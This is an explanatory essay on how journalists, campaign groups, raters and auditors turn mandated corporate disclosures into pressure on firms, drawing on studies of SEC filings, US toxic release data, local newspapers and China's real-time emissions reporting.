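# How information intermediaries turn mandated disclosures into pressure on firms

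## Why a disclosure rule depends on people who read the disclosures

Mandated disclosure legally requires a firm to publish specified information, or to report it to an authority that may publish it. Governments often use it when they would rather not set a limit, levy a tax or ban a product. In the United States, food companies print nutrition labels, factories report the toxic chemicals they release, and companies that sell shares to the public file their accounts. California's SB 53 extends the method to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual justification is that buyers, investors and neighbours will read the disclosures and act on them, which will lead the firm to behave better.

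Most of the people a disclosure is meant to inform never look at the data, but firms sometimes change anyway. A 2015 article in The Regulatory Review gives some examples. A rule that made water utilities tell customers about contaminants led large utilities to cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent, although a household can do little to change its water supply. After Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, posted ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the centres with poor ratings, even though the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. The managers may simply have disliked looking bad, but they could look bad only to people who had learnt of the figures.

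### How few people open an annual report

Download records give an unusually direct count of how many people read company accounts. Public companies in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which immediately puts it online in a free database, EDGAR. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) uses the database's server log for 2003 to 2012 to count how often investors requested these reports. The average publicly traded firm's report drew 28.4 requests on the day of filing and the day after. Over five days the average was only 28.9, and the median firm had nine requests on the filing day, according to the passage reprinted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018). Even General Electric, which had many small shareholders, recorded only 800 downloads of its 2013 annual report from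 its own website in a year.

Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do no fundamental research on stocks. That conclusion is stronger than the download count supports. A server log records addresses but not whether a person or a program is using them, so the researchers needed a rule for identifying machines. The rule on the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log* page, where they share an extended version of the data, is to exclude every web crawler that identifies itself and then treat any address with 50 or more downloads in a day as a robot. The count therefore deliberately excludes an investment firm whose software fetches every new filing. It also excludes people who get the figures elsewhere. Li and Sun's *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* lists company websites, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg among the sources that the log doesn't cover.

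The omitted readers matter. Robot requests had "spiked" since 2008 while human requests stayed flat, according to *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, an article about the Notre Dame study. In *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015) tracked all EDGAR traffic from 2008 to 2011 and found that the average user visited very few times a quarter, while a small group visited almost daily and opened many filings.

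The figure of 28.4 is a much better estimate of how many investors open an annual report themselves than of how many use what is in it. Others can get the information through intermediaries, which are people or bodies that collect, interpret or rank what firms disclose and pass the result on. A hedge fund that reads filings and trades on them does not quite qualify, because it keeps what it learns, although its trades may affect the firm by moving its share price. Even with professional readers, the market may be slow to absorb a disclosure. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* found that positive changes of wording in company reports predicted positive abnormal returns later on, which suggests that investors had not fully absorbed the reports on the day they came out.

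### The action cycle, and where the intermediary enters

Unlike a pollution limit, a disclosure rule leaves a firm to work out what to do from other people's reactions. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes this process as an "action cycle". Users perceive and weigh the new information that a disclosure system produces, then act. The firm perceives and weighs what the users did, then responds.

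Disclosure changes what firms do only if people use the information in decisions they were already making. The information must be useful to them, reach them when and where they make the decision, and come in a form they understand. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows in Los Angeles meet all these conditions. Labels on hazardous substances in workplaces have had little impact, partly because workers have little choice about where they work. Firms must also be able to respond to customers' choices and interpret them correctly. A carmaker may see sales of a rollover-prone model fall and still need three or four years to design a new one. A cereal company may blame a rival's advertising for lost sales when its customers in fact wanted less sugar.

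Fung and colleagues also distinguish between a rule that has effects, meaning it changes what people do, and one that is effective, meaning those changes serve the rule's purpose. A shopper who uses the nutrition label to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat has changed her behaviour, but not in a way that serves the lawmakers' aim of reducing heart disease.

Many users cannot manage the reading alone. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, give third parties a potentially critical role in turning complex data into something people can use. That work falls between publication and the user's decision, and spelling it out gives a chain of five steps:

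1. **Collect.** The intermediary gathers disclosures, often from many firms or offices.
2. **Interpret.** It turns them into a comparison, a grade or a story.
3. **Deliver.** It gets the result to an audience, meaning people who can impose a cost or a benefit on the firm: customers, investors, staff, neighbours, regulators.
4. **The audience acts.** It buys elsewhere, sells shares, complains or opens an inquiry.
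5. **The firm responds.** It notices, and changes its conduct or at least its figures.

American environmental groups acted as intermediaries when they took the toxic pollution data that factories must report, ranked the factories and made the ranking searchable by zip code. Local newspapers do similar work for a factory's neighbours, and economists have studied whether it affects emissions. With medical errors, this process has broken down. Records of disciplinary action against doctors sometimes stayed scattered across county courthouses, where nobody collected them, and even where hospital report cards existed, most patients kept asking their doctor, family and friends. To judge whether disclosure puts pressure on firms in a given industry, one has to find out who reads the data, who pays those readers, who acts on the result and what the firm changes.

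Firms often act before the public responds to a disclosure. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Fung and colleagues attribute this to managers who try to predict how customers, employees or investors will react, and act on those predictions.

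### An invented example

Suppose a factory releases a solvent, legally, and has to report how much. Cleaning up would cost $8m. Its managers put the chance that an intermediary notices the figure and publicises it at 0.5. They think the publicity would reach a fifth of the people who matter to the business, and that if all of those people reacted the firm would lose $50m. The expected cost of carrying on as before is

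0.5 × 0.2 × $50m = $5m,

which is less than $8m, so the factory goes on releasing solvent. Then a campaign group puts the same data on a searchable map, and the share of the audience that hears of it doubles to 0.4. The expected cost becomes $10m, and cleaning up is now the cheaper course. The law, the emissions and the public's feelings about solvent have all stayed as they were.

In general, the firm cleans up when its expected loss, which is the chance of notice times the reach times the full loss, exceeds the cost of cleaning up. In this example, reach must exceed 0.32. With a 0.5 chance of notice, even complete reach produces an expected loss of only $25m, so no amount of coverage would prompt a $30m clean-up.

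Accuracy matters as well as reach. If a careless intermediary would condemn the factory with probability 0.1 even after a clean-up, the clean-up saves only (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.4 × $50m = $8m, and the firm only breaks even. If the firm can lower the reported figure for $1m by changing its method of estimation, it will probably do that instead. Such gaming improves a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Fung and colleagues report that some manufacturers made such "paper" changes to their toxic pollution figures.

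The arithmetic assumes that losses rise in proportion to reach and that managers can guess the probabilities. In practice, one regulator or one large customer may matter more to a firm than ten thousand newspaper readers.

### Readers, testers and auditors

Intermediaries get their facts from different sources. The environmental groups that produce zip-code rankings read disclosures. The American magazine *Consumer Reports* tests products itself. An auditor examines a firm's records to verify its claims, and the firm grants the access and often pays the auditor's fee.

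When a firm publishes a false number, someone who only reads disclosures will usually pass the error on in a ranking. A tester may catch it. A competent and honest auditor makes the firm's numbers safer for everyone else to use. Testers don't need a disclosure rule when they can buy a product, such as a toaster, and try it, but they can't buy a sample of a hospital's error records.

Two further terms describe what an intermediary produces, wherever it gets its facts. A rater reduces information about firms to a grade, score or rank. A watchdog looks for breaches of the law or of a firm's own promises and publicises any it finds.

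### The case that mandated disclosure fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticize laws that make one party give another a standard set of facts before a decision, such as the terms of a loan, the risks of an operation or the small print of a contract. They surveyed the empirical literature and found that such laws generally fail to improve decisions. They think the failure is built into the method, because lawmakers must choose the right facts, firms must assemble and present them properly, and people must then read, understand and use them, and these conditions are rarely all met.

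The number of disclosures makes reading them harder. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) counts 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical mortgage closing, a figure that Bubb (2015) repeats in his review, *TMI?* Many people also do not want to make the decisions that disclosures are meant to inform. In one study that Ben-Shahar and his coauthor cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information and 33.2 on wanting to make their own medical decisions. Their book says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The two professors argue that it does harm because its fixed costs weigh most on small firms, its benefits go mostly to the educated, and legislators who have passed a disclosure rule feel excused from trying harder remedies.

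Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt an older argument in law and economics that a few careful readers can discipline a seller on behalf of all its customers. If there were enough such readers, they reason, firms would volunteer the information and the mandate would be unnecessary. Careful readers may also win better terms only for themselves. Comcast, the cable company, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they gave notice within 30 days, but this didn't help customers who hadn't read the fine print.

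The two professors are also doubtful about consumer watchdogs. They write that such groups can and do get information without a mandate, often from users' feedback and their own trials, and that what the groups publish may be no easier to use than the disclosures were. Yet the same paper ends by commending services much like intermediaries. It argues that people want advice more than data, and that the market supplies advice through *Consumer Reports*, Michelin stars and eBay seller ratings. A press piece reposted by The Living Library likewise reports Ben-Shahar's view that people must rely on intermediaries in complex transactions. The two professors dispute that intermediaries need a disclosure rule to work from.

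Intermediaries can probably manage without mandated disclosure when they assess toasters, but that argument is much weaker for a factory's emissions. Fung and colleagues point out that journalists and consumer groups cannot compel disclosure, and that only government can require comparable measures, formats and dates from every firm. A ranking is hard to build without that consistency. The evidence that disclosure fails also comes largely from borrowers, patients and consumers who each have to cope with a form alone. It has less bearing on data that one specialist reads on behalf of thousands, and volume is less of a problem for someone whose job is to read a single kind of form.

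The researcher in The Regulatory Review objected that the two professors assume disclosure can work only through consumers, when utilities and dialysis centres changed without them. The researcher also argued that gaming shows firms take a score seriously, since a firm distorts a score only if it expects the score to hurt. That is true, but the factory that spends $1m on its estimates because it fears the ranking does not make the air any cleaner by doing so.

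Bubb accepts much of the critique but rejects the presumption against disclosure drawn from it. He would test each rule and keep those that work. Some disclosures work by making a fact more prominent, even when people learn little. Posting calorie counts on menus cut the calories in the average Starbucks purchase by 6 percent, although customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not improve significantly.

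In *Information Flooding*, Schulz (2015) blames firms for much of the overload. Wells Fargo began deducting customers' largest payments first, which multiplied overdraft fees and raised its profits by about $500m a year. The bank announced the change in a single bullet point in a long document, and a judge found that it had gone to great lengths to bury the change. Schulz thinks reforming disclosures is futile because firms will always adapt faster than the rules. Schulz would instead have government encourage intermediaries to enter the fields that lack them.

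The evidence for the action cycle is also disputed. Reviewing *Full Disclosure*, the 2007 book by Fung, Graham and Weil, for Brookings, one reader saw no persuasive evidence that any of the policies in it had been effective. Fung, Graham and Weil had read the evidence more favourably. Choosing between such readings requires natural experiments, which use an event outside the firms' control to separate cause from correlation.

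Weil and colleagues warn that intermediaries may have agendas at odds with those of the people they claim to represent. An earlier paper by the same group gives the example of a local environmental organisation that exaggerates a toxic threat to recruit members, leading residents who believe it to move house.

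## Journalists, campaigners and toxic release data in the United States

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the hazardous chemicals that American plants release into the air, water and land. Congress created it in 1986, after disasters at Bhopal in India and Love Canal in New York State, where residents had often not known what the local plant was handling. In the years covered by the main studies, a manufacturing plant with more than ten full-time employees had to file a separate form for each listed substance it made or used above a threshold amount. The list grew from about 300 substances to about 650. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures on 19 June 1989. Many of the releases are legal. Reported releases fell by about 43 percent over the first eleven years, although economists dispute how much of that fall the inventory caused.

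A release figure in pounds means little to a resident. In 1993 about 23,000 facilities reported a total of more than 2.8 billion pounds. As Bui and Mayer (2002) point out in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, that total combines arsenic, mercury and dioxin with substances such as acetone that are more benign, at least in small quantities. A plant that releases 1,000 pounds of acetone looks a hundred times worse than one that releases ten pounds of something far more poisonous. The figures also leave out chimney height, wind direction and the number of people living downwind. The published data did not indicate which substances cause cancer until after 1993.

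### Reporters and investors in 1989

Anyone could order the figures from the EPA for free or look them up through a local library, but Bui and Mayer think most households heard about them from the news. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari report in *Information Regulation* (2003) that the *Philadelphia Inquirer* named important polluters in Pennsylvania the day after the figures first came out. In 1991 the *Los Angeles Times* printed a list of the leading local polluters, with their addresses and the health effects of what they released. Bui and Mayer counted more than 430 reports in major newspapers between 1988 and 1995, excluding community papers, whose archives they could not search.

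In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied which firms reporters chose to cover in 1989. The more air emissions or off-site shipments of toxic waste a firm reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it. This is a reasonable way to choose a story on deadline, but a plant releasing small amounts of a very dangerous substance could escape attention.

Hamilton then looked at investors. Publicly held companies accounted for nearly three quarters of the releases, and on the day the figures came out the average reporting firm lost $4.1m in stock value beyond what general market movements would explain. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, cites the same study as finding that firms whose pollution records received press coverage lost no more than firms whose records did not. If investors did react to the data, they apparently got it from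 somewhere other than the press.

Share prices may not have reacted much to the toxic release data. An event study such as Hamilton's compares a share's return on a given day with its expected return and attributes the difference to the news. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, objects that the event fell on the same day for every firm. If other news hurt polluting industries that day, many share prices would fall together, and counting each fall as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant loss among petroleum companies. She did not repeat the test for other industries, so the average loss Hamilton found may still hold, but with more uncertainty than he reported.

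Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari cite work by Konar and Cohen in which the firms with the largest falls in share price later cut their on-site emissions more than others in their industry. Investor pressure could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that a very dirty firm usually has more cheap ways to clean up than a fairly clean one.

### Scorecard turns pounds into risk

In 1998 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, launched Scorecard, a website where residents could enter a zip code and see the pollution reported around them. It later added an estimate of cancer risk for each factory. Environmental Defense Fund's *Website Shows Factory-By-Factory Cancer Risks In Air* describes how the group calculated the added risk of cancer from each plant's latest report of the pounds it had released and the EPA's estimates of how much of those releases reached people nearby.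 Users could rank plants nationally, by state or by county.

Three plants tied for the worst score in the country, an added cancer risk of one in a thousand. One of them made brake parts in a small town in Arkansas. Most of the nearly 6,000 plants scored showed no significant cancer risk from their air emissions, which is useful information for people living near a plant who have seen only that it emits a large number of pounds. The group's toxicologist said the figures were statistical estimates, suitable for comparing plants and tracking progress but not certain. Plants could post their own measurements on the site for free.

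Scorecard therefore rated plants as well as relaying the inventory, using a measure that the government had the data to publish but had not. It did no testing of its own, so a plant's score was only as accurate as the plant's report.

The evidence that Scorecard reduced pollution is weak. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Environmental Defense Still Shining Bright Light On Polluting Companies* (2003) reported that releases of recognised carcinogens fell by 20 percent between 2000 and 2001, and releases of chemicals linked to developmental problems by 24 percent. Those figures do not isolate the website's effect, because reported releases were already falling before it opened and the group did not compare plants that Scorecard exposed with plants that it did not. A better test would follow plants that ranked low by weight but high by cancer risk, since the new calculation made them stand out.

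Campaigners also took the data directly to plants and elected officials. According to Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari, the EPA has documented more than 40 cases in which people used right-to-know information to improve environmental quality, though this count includes only successes and so doesn't measure how often such campaigns fail.

### What house prices reveal about the neighbours

Economists have used house prices to test whether residents noticed the toxic release data. If buyers learn that a plant is dirtier than they thought, they should offer less for nearby houses. Bui and Mayer tested this in Massachusetts between 1987 and 1992, using price indexes for each zip code based on repeat sales of the same homes. The first release of the data had virtually no effect on prices, and neither did later reductions in emissions. They could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that even an unusually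 large reduction raised prices by more than 0.5 percent. The result was the same where many people read newspapers, which is evidence against the view that the press was getting the information to residents.

Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari measured distance more finely, adding up the emissions within successive quarter-mile rings around each property. Their sample was 40,863 home sales in and around Philadelphia from the year before and the year after the data were first released. They found that prices fell in response to the new information, but not for plants more than a mile away or very close by. People living next to a plant perhaps already knew about its emissions.

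In 1998 the EPA extended the inventory to several heavily polluting industries. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland used the change to test the effect again, with national sales data from the property website Zillow. News coverage of the new figures lowered sale prices, but only within half a mile of plants reporting more than 100 tons.

Differences in geographic scale may explain much of the disagreement. A circle with a radius of half a mile covers about 0.8 square miles. Suppose a zip code covers ten square miles, with houses spread evenly across it, and prices inside the circle fall by 5 percent. The average for the zip code then falls by only 0.4 percent, which is too small for Bui and Mayer to have ruled out. Scale doesn't explain why the Philadelphia study found no effect for the very nearest plants while Moulton and colleagues found an effect only close in. The later study covered newly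 reporting industries and the largest polluters, whose releases even close neighbours may have underestimated.

Even a clear fall in house prices would not necessarily put pressure on the plant, because homeowners bear the loss. Bui and Mayer note that a manufacturer that wants cheap land to expand may even gain. Neighbours put pressure on the plant only if they do more than move away.

### How a rare story can deter a plant

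In *Press and leaks* (2018), the economist Pamela Campa tested whether plants pollute less when more newspapers have their offices nearby. The November 2012 draft of the paper sets out the model behind the test.

In the model, residents buy a local firm's product and also suffer from its emissions. They can't see whether the firm uses clean or dirty technology, and they don't look up the data. They find out only if a newspaper writes about it, and then they buy less. Each newspaper within range writes about a dirty plant with some probability p, so it stays silent with probability 1 − p. Multiplying the chances of silence gives the chance that no paper writes anything, and the chance of at least one story is

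P = 1 − ∏(1 − p).

With three papers and p = 0.02 for each, P is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. This assumes that papers decide independently. When p is small, adding the probabilities gives nearly the same answer, here 6 percent, and Campa uses that shortcut. She also found that a newspaper's chance of covering a plant is roughly inversely proportional to its distance from the plant. Her measure, newspaper density, therefore adds up one divided by the distance in miles for every paper within 20 miles. A paper five miles away contributes 0.2 and one ten miles away contributes 0.1. The total is an index of exposure, not a probability, because papers do not cover as many as a fifth of the plants five miles away.

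Like the factory with the solvent, the firm compares its expected loss with the extra cost of being clean. The expected loss is P, the chance of a story, times the sales the firm would lose from one. Suppose a story would lose the firm $20m in sales and clean technology costs an extra $1m. With one paper nearby, the expected loss is 0.02 × $20m = $0.4m, so the firm stays dirty. With three, it is about $1.2m, so the firm cleans up, even though there was a 94 percent chance that no paper would have run a story. Once the firm is clean, there is nothing to report. The plants that would attract the most coverage have the most reason to avoid it, so a shortage of stories does not prove that the press has no influence.

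Stories are scarce. In the draft, Campa looked at plants that had been among their state's top 20 polluters at least once, in states with some coverage, and found an article for 5.3 percent of plant-years. Having three newspapers five miles away instead of one raised the probability of coverage by only 0.36 percentage points. For that increase to justify spending an extra $100,000 on cleaner production, a story would have to cost the firm about $28m. Either publicity is very expensive, managers overestimate how likely it is, or the true chance is higher than she measured. She may have missed some stories, because she searched only for articles that appeared within five days of the data release and mentioned the plant, its town or county, and the EPA.

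Newspapers get money from readers and advertisers, and a polluter can be an advertiser. In an extension of her model, Campa lets firms buy newspapers' silence through advertising or bribes. Silence costs more when there are more papers, because any one of them could break the story alone, and the firm has to pay each enough to give that up. Campa could not test this because she had no data on which firms advertised in which papers.

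### How large the newspaper effect is

Campa's draft opens with two Chevron oil refineries that reported similar emissions in 2003. Local papers repeatedly covered the one in Contra Costa County, California, and its emissions fell by 50 percent by 2009. The one in Jackson County, Mississippi, had a single newspaper within 20 miles and no coverage of its emissions, which fell by 7 percent. Because California and Mississippi also differ in many other ways, her main estimates compare plants in the same county, industry and year, controlling for the income, education, density and other characteristics of the population around each plant.

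| Comparison | Version | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper density at the 95th percentile, against the 5th | 2012 draft | 15% lower |
| Three papers five miles away, against one | 2012 draft | 3.8% lower |
| Four papers five miles away, against one | 2018 article, as reported by Pacific Standard | 9% lower |
| Consumer-goods plants after coverage, against plants without coverage | 2018 article | 29% lower |
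| No newspapers within 20 miles of any plant, against the actual number | 2012 draft | 3% higher |
| The same, for plants making final goods | 2012 draft | 11% higher |

The 15 percent figure compares plants with very different exposure to newspapers. A plant at the 5th percentile has no newspaper within 20 miles, while one at the 95th has the equivalent of nearly eight papers five miles away. The draft's estimate of 3.8 percent for two extra papers scales to about 5.7 percent for three, which is rather smaller than the published estimate of 9 percent described in the Pacific Standard article *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*. The 29 percent figure measures what happens after a story has appeared. A preliminary version, Campa's *Press and Firms Accountability* (2012), also contains a 29 percent figure, but that one is the difference associated with being nine miles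 closer to a newspaper.

Campa's draft attributes most of the effect to plants making final goods, and the published article finds it only in consumer-goods industries. She takes this as a sign that firms fear losing customers. That fits the model, but the draft counts electricity companies among the sellers of final goods, and households often cannot buy their electricity elsewhere. The pressure on these companies may come from politicians and regulators who read the same newspapers. Bui, who studied refineries, thinks the most probable way disclosure led to cleaner plants is that state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly. Campaigners against pollution in China have also appealed to regulators.

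### Whether newspapers are the cause

Newspapers and clean plants might both be more common in prosperous, well-educated places, so Campa tested this explanation in several ways. When she replaced newspapers with universities, which also cluster in such places, she found no significant relation to emissions. She also found no clear effect of newspapers in eight states where her search had turned up no coverage, and where a nearby newspaper should therefore pose no threat to a plant, though this estimate was imprecise. Among plants belonging to the same company, those near more newspapers still tended to report lower emissions, but this result was only marginally significant.

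Her comparison of dioxin and lead is stronger evidence. Newspapers were more likely to cover plants that emitted more dioxin, even allowing for total emissions, and dioxin emissions were lower where newspaper density was higher. Lead attracted no additional coverage, and lead emissions showed no such pattern. It is hard to see why a general preference for clean air among educated residents would reduce dioxin emissions but not lead emissions.

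Campa also calculated that an unmeasured difference between places would have to matter 2.5 times as much as all the differences she had measured to explain the result away. The measured differences included the main known reasons why newspapers open and close. But she conceded in the draft that she could not rule out such an unmeasured difference without something closer to a natural experiment.

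The published article improves on this by following plants over time. Emissions from consumer-goods plants dropped after newspapers covered them. Their earlier trend had shown no sign of differing from that of plants without coverage. However, reporters write about plants with high figures, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one regardless of coverage. The similar earlier trends make this explanation for the drop less likely, but coverage was not random. Individual examples are even less reliable evidence. Pacific Standard describes a Massachusetts power plant that released almost a million pounds in 2000. A local paper ranked it third in the state in 2002, and the data the plant submitted later that year showed 400,000 pounds. An annual report filed in 2002 would normally cover 2001, in which case the reduction came before the article. Campa does not claim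 a direct link for any particular plant.

These studies all use reported emissions, which firms may estimate instead of measuring. If plants near newspapers underreport, some of the measured effect comes from misreporting. Campa thinks this is unlikely because the EPA inspects large polluters, which have the most reason to underreport. Bui trusts the data less. She describes it as full of errors, with quality checks on only about 50 plants at a time.

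### When the local paper closes

Newspaper closures offer a different test, because they remove a potential watchdog while the plant stays where it is. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2021) used closures to study legal violations at local facilities of publicly listed companies. They took their records from Violation Tracker, a database of more than 310,000 enforcement cases compiled by the research group Good Jobs First, and their sample included 33 closures of daily newspapers affecting 45 counties. They found that violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent after a closure.

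Heese and colleagues report that local economic conditions, the local level of fraud and the condition of the firms do not explain their result. These checks matter because newspapers often close because their town is in decline, and struggling firms may cut corners. The study may also have understated the effect, since its data contain only violations that an authority caught. If reporters used to tip off the authorities, a closure would hide some misconduct as well as encourage it.

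The study supports Campa's general claim that firms behave better when local reporters are around, but it is only indirect evidence about toxic releases. The violations it covers range from workplace safety breaches to securities fraud, which the press has a record of detecting. The releases in the inventory, by contrast, are often lawful. The number of violations also rose only slightly. Penalties rose much more, which suggests that the offences became more serious or that the authorities punished them more heavily.

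American communities have since lost much of this scrutiny. About 1,800 community newspapers, around a fifth of the total, closed or merged after 2004, according to a University of North Carolina count cited by Pacific Standard. Campa doubts that online media will take over the work of examining the EPA's figures, because an outlet with readers all over the world has little reason to write about one local plant. She told the magazine that people might know everything about Apple or Google but nothing about the company in their own neighbourhood.

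## Campaign groups and real-time pollution data in China

In China, sensors on the chimneys and waste pipes of the largest polluters send readings to the authorities around the clock. Since 2013, the central government has required provinces and cities to publish the hourly figures online. The websites also give each plant's legal limits, so anyone can check whether it is breaking them. An American factory, by contrast, reports its toxic releases once a year and may estimate them. By January 2020, the Chinese system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions.

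More than 33 percent of plants violated a pollution limit in 2019, according to *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024). On a typical day, about 0.9 percent violated air limits and about 0.3 percent violated water limits.

Enforcement falls to local environmental bureaus. A bureau can impose a large fine only after it has confirmed the violation on site, issued a warning, given the plant a month to improve and inspected it again. Buntaine and colleagues visited two bureaus, joined some inspections and learnt that officials also have reasons to hold back. Local politicians, who can help or harm a regulator's career, want growth and unofficially ask for leniency towards important employers. But they also fear protests about pollution, which can end careers. Officials therefore tend to be lax until the public gets angry. Almost all the large plants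 the researchers saw already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but switched some of it off at times because it uses so much energy.

### The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs

Hourly readings are spread over many government websites, which makes it hard to check a single company. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Chinese campaign group founded by the former investigative reporter Ma Jun, gathers official pollution records into a public database called Blue Map. Companies that buy from Chinese factories can look up a supplier there and, if it has a violation on record, ask it to explain what happened and show that it has fixed the problem. The supplier may care more about losing the order than about a fine. None of the trials described below measured how much pollution this pressure from buyers prevents.

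Other campaigners report violations directly to the regulator. The environment ministry runs a national hotline and website for complaints, and every city's environmental bureau has an account on Weibo, a social media platform similar to Twitter. In 2018 one group in Jiangsu province filed 1,579 complaints on Weibo about violations it had found in the published readings.

### Complaints assigned by lot

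Campaigners choose their targets, so a plant that improves after a complaint might have improved anyway. To avoid this problem, Buntaine and colleagues randomly decided which of the 24,620 plants would face complaints if they broke a limit. About one seventh faced none. Five sevenths faced private complaints. For these, volunteers sent the local bureau a direct message, used the ministry's website or hotline, or telephoned the plant. The remaining seventh faced public complaints, which volunteers posted on Weibo, tagging the bureau. Public and private complaints used essentially the same wording.

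The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020. Each day an algorithm flagged plants whose average readings had exceeded a limit, and graduate students checked the results without knowing which experimental group a plant belonged to. The checks were needed because sensors often keep running after production stops and can then record misleadingly high concentrations. The students accepted only 5,366 of the 12,596 apparent violations, at 2,363 plants, so a campaign group that published the raw alerts would have been wrong more than half the time.

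Volunteers recruited through three environmental groups filed 2,941 complaints. The table compares plants assigned to each kind of complaint with plants assigned to none.

| Outcome | Private complaints | Public complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on a given day | 24% lower | 62% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions | 4% lower, not statistically significant | 12.2% lower |
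| Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution | 1% lower, not statistically significant | 3.7% lower |

Untreated plants had about 94 violations for every 10,000 days of operation. Private complaints reduced that to about 71, and public ones to about 36. The fall in water pollution is the least certain of the results for public complaints, and is significant only at the 10 percent level. These averages include plants that never broke a limit and so never drew a complaint. The drop in violations came almost entirely from plants that had committed violations in the seven weeks before the experiment.

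The plants that improved spent more days below 40 percent of the permitted concentration, rather than settling just under their limits. This is what one would expect if they had turned their pollution-control equipment back on, which was fairly cheap. A plant that had to buy new equipment might have put up with the complaints for longer.

### Why the public complaints worked better

The bureaus already had the emissions readings, but the complaints showed officials that somebody cared about them. Public complaints also showed everyone else that the bureaus knew about the emissions.

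The much larger effect of public posts must come from something besides plants realising that someone is watching them. A post alerts both the plant and its regulator, but so did complaining privately to both. Telephoning a plant had about the same effect as complaining to its regulator, and doing both added little.

In a further experiment, Buntaine and colleagues hired a social media company to promote a random half of the Weibo posts, which raised the average number of "likes" and "shares" from 0.66 to 10.56. The chance that the bureau replied rose by about 6 percentage points from 15.5 percent, or roughly 40 percent. Replies doubled in length, and the chance of a documented on-site inspection rose by nearly 65 percent. The complaints were otherwise alike, so the regulator must have been responding to their visibility.

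It is striking, and a little worrying, that ten clicks could do this. The clicks were bought, and a company could presumably buy some to direct inspectors to a competitor, although the violations in this experiment were real.

For a campaign group, replies are a poor guide to what a complaint achieves. Regulators sent 1,161 formal responses to the 2,941 complaints, or about 39 for every 100, a far higher rate than for the Weibo posts. Unless officials often answered the same complaint twice, they must have replied to private complaints more often than to public ones, yet the private ones had less effect.

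Buntaine and colleagues tested other explanations and found little support for them. The posts did not prompt other citizens to complain. Suspicious sensor readings did not become more common, which suggests that plants were not tampering with the data. Threatening in a private message to contact higher authorities or a newspaper had no significant effect on the bureau, though some of these estimates were imprecise. Makers of consumer goods did not respond consistently more than other firms, in contrast to Campa's finding for American plants near newspapers. In China, the pressure seems to have come through the regulator rather than customers.

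Promotion incentives may explain why officials responded to the public complaints. Bureau chiefs usually win promotion after completing a five-year term, and those in the last three years of a term responded more. Before the experiment, more violations had also occurred under chiefs with stronger promotion incentives, which is consistent with officials tolerating pollution for the sake of growth until it threatens to cause trouble. This evidence is only suggestive, because officials' career stages could not be randomly assigned.

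### Whether the pollution moved elsewhere

A complaint could move an inspector from one plant to another. If so, the plants that nobody complained about would pollute more, and comparing the two groups would make the complaints look more effective than they were.

To test for this, Buntaine and colleagues varied the share of plants exposed to complaints across cities. They assigned 95 percent of plants to one of the complaint groups in 60 percent of cities, and 70 percent of plants in the rest. If a bureau can manage only a fixed number of inspections, complaints about some plants leave fewer inspections for the others, so untreated plants should do worse in the cities where more plants face complaints.

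The researchers found no significant sign of this, as untreated plants had similar violation rates in both sets of cities. Plants in the complaint groups had 20 percent fewer violations in cities where more of their neighbours also faced complaints, and sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was about 3.5 percent lower in those cities. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level. Plants do not control the monitoring stations that took the outdoor readings, so the lower readings are further evidence that plants had not merely doctored their own figures.

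A weakness of the test is that every city had many plants exposed to complaints. If bureaus had already shifted all the inspectors they could when 70 percent of plants were exposed, raising the share to 95 percent would not reveal the shift. Still, the results make it unlikely that pollution merely moved elsewhere.

Filing a complaint took a volunteer less than five minutes. At average Chinese wages, complaining publicly about every violation in the country would cost around 170,000 yuan a year in labour. The researchers calculate that this could prevent 51,000 violations if plants kept responding as they did in the experiment. The cost estimate excludes finding and checking the violations, and what the plants spend on running their equipment. Officials might also grow used to the posts if there were tens of thousands of them. Research grants and volunteers covered the costs of the experiment,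 so a permanent scheme would need another way to pay for the checking.

### Rating cities on what they publish

Local governments can hinder this work by not publishing what they should. Since 2009 IPE has scored cities on whether they follow national rules for disclosing pollution information, including company violations, emissions data and responses to complaints. A city that does exactly what the law requires gets 60 points out of 100, and it can earn the other 40 by making the information timely and easy to use. A city with heavy air pollution can still score well if it discloses that pollution.

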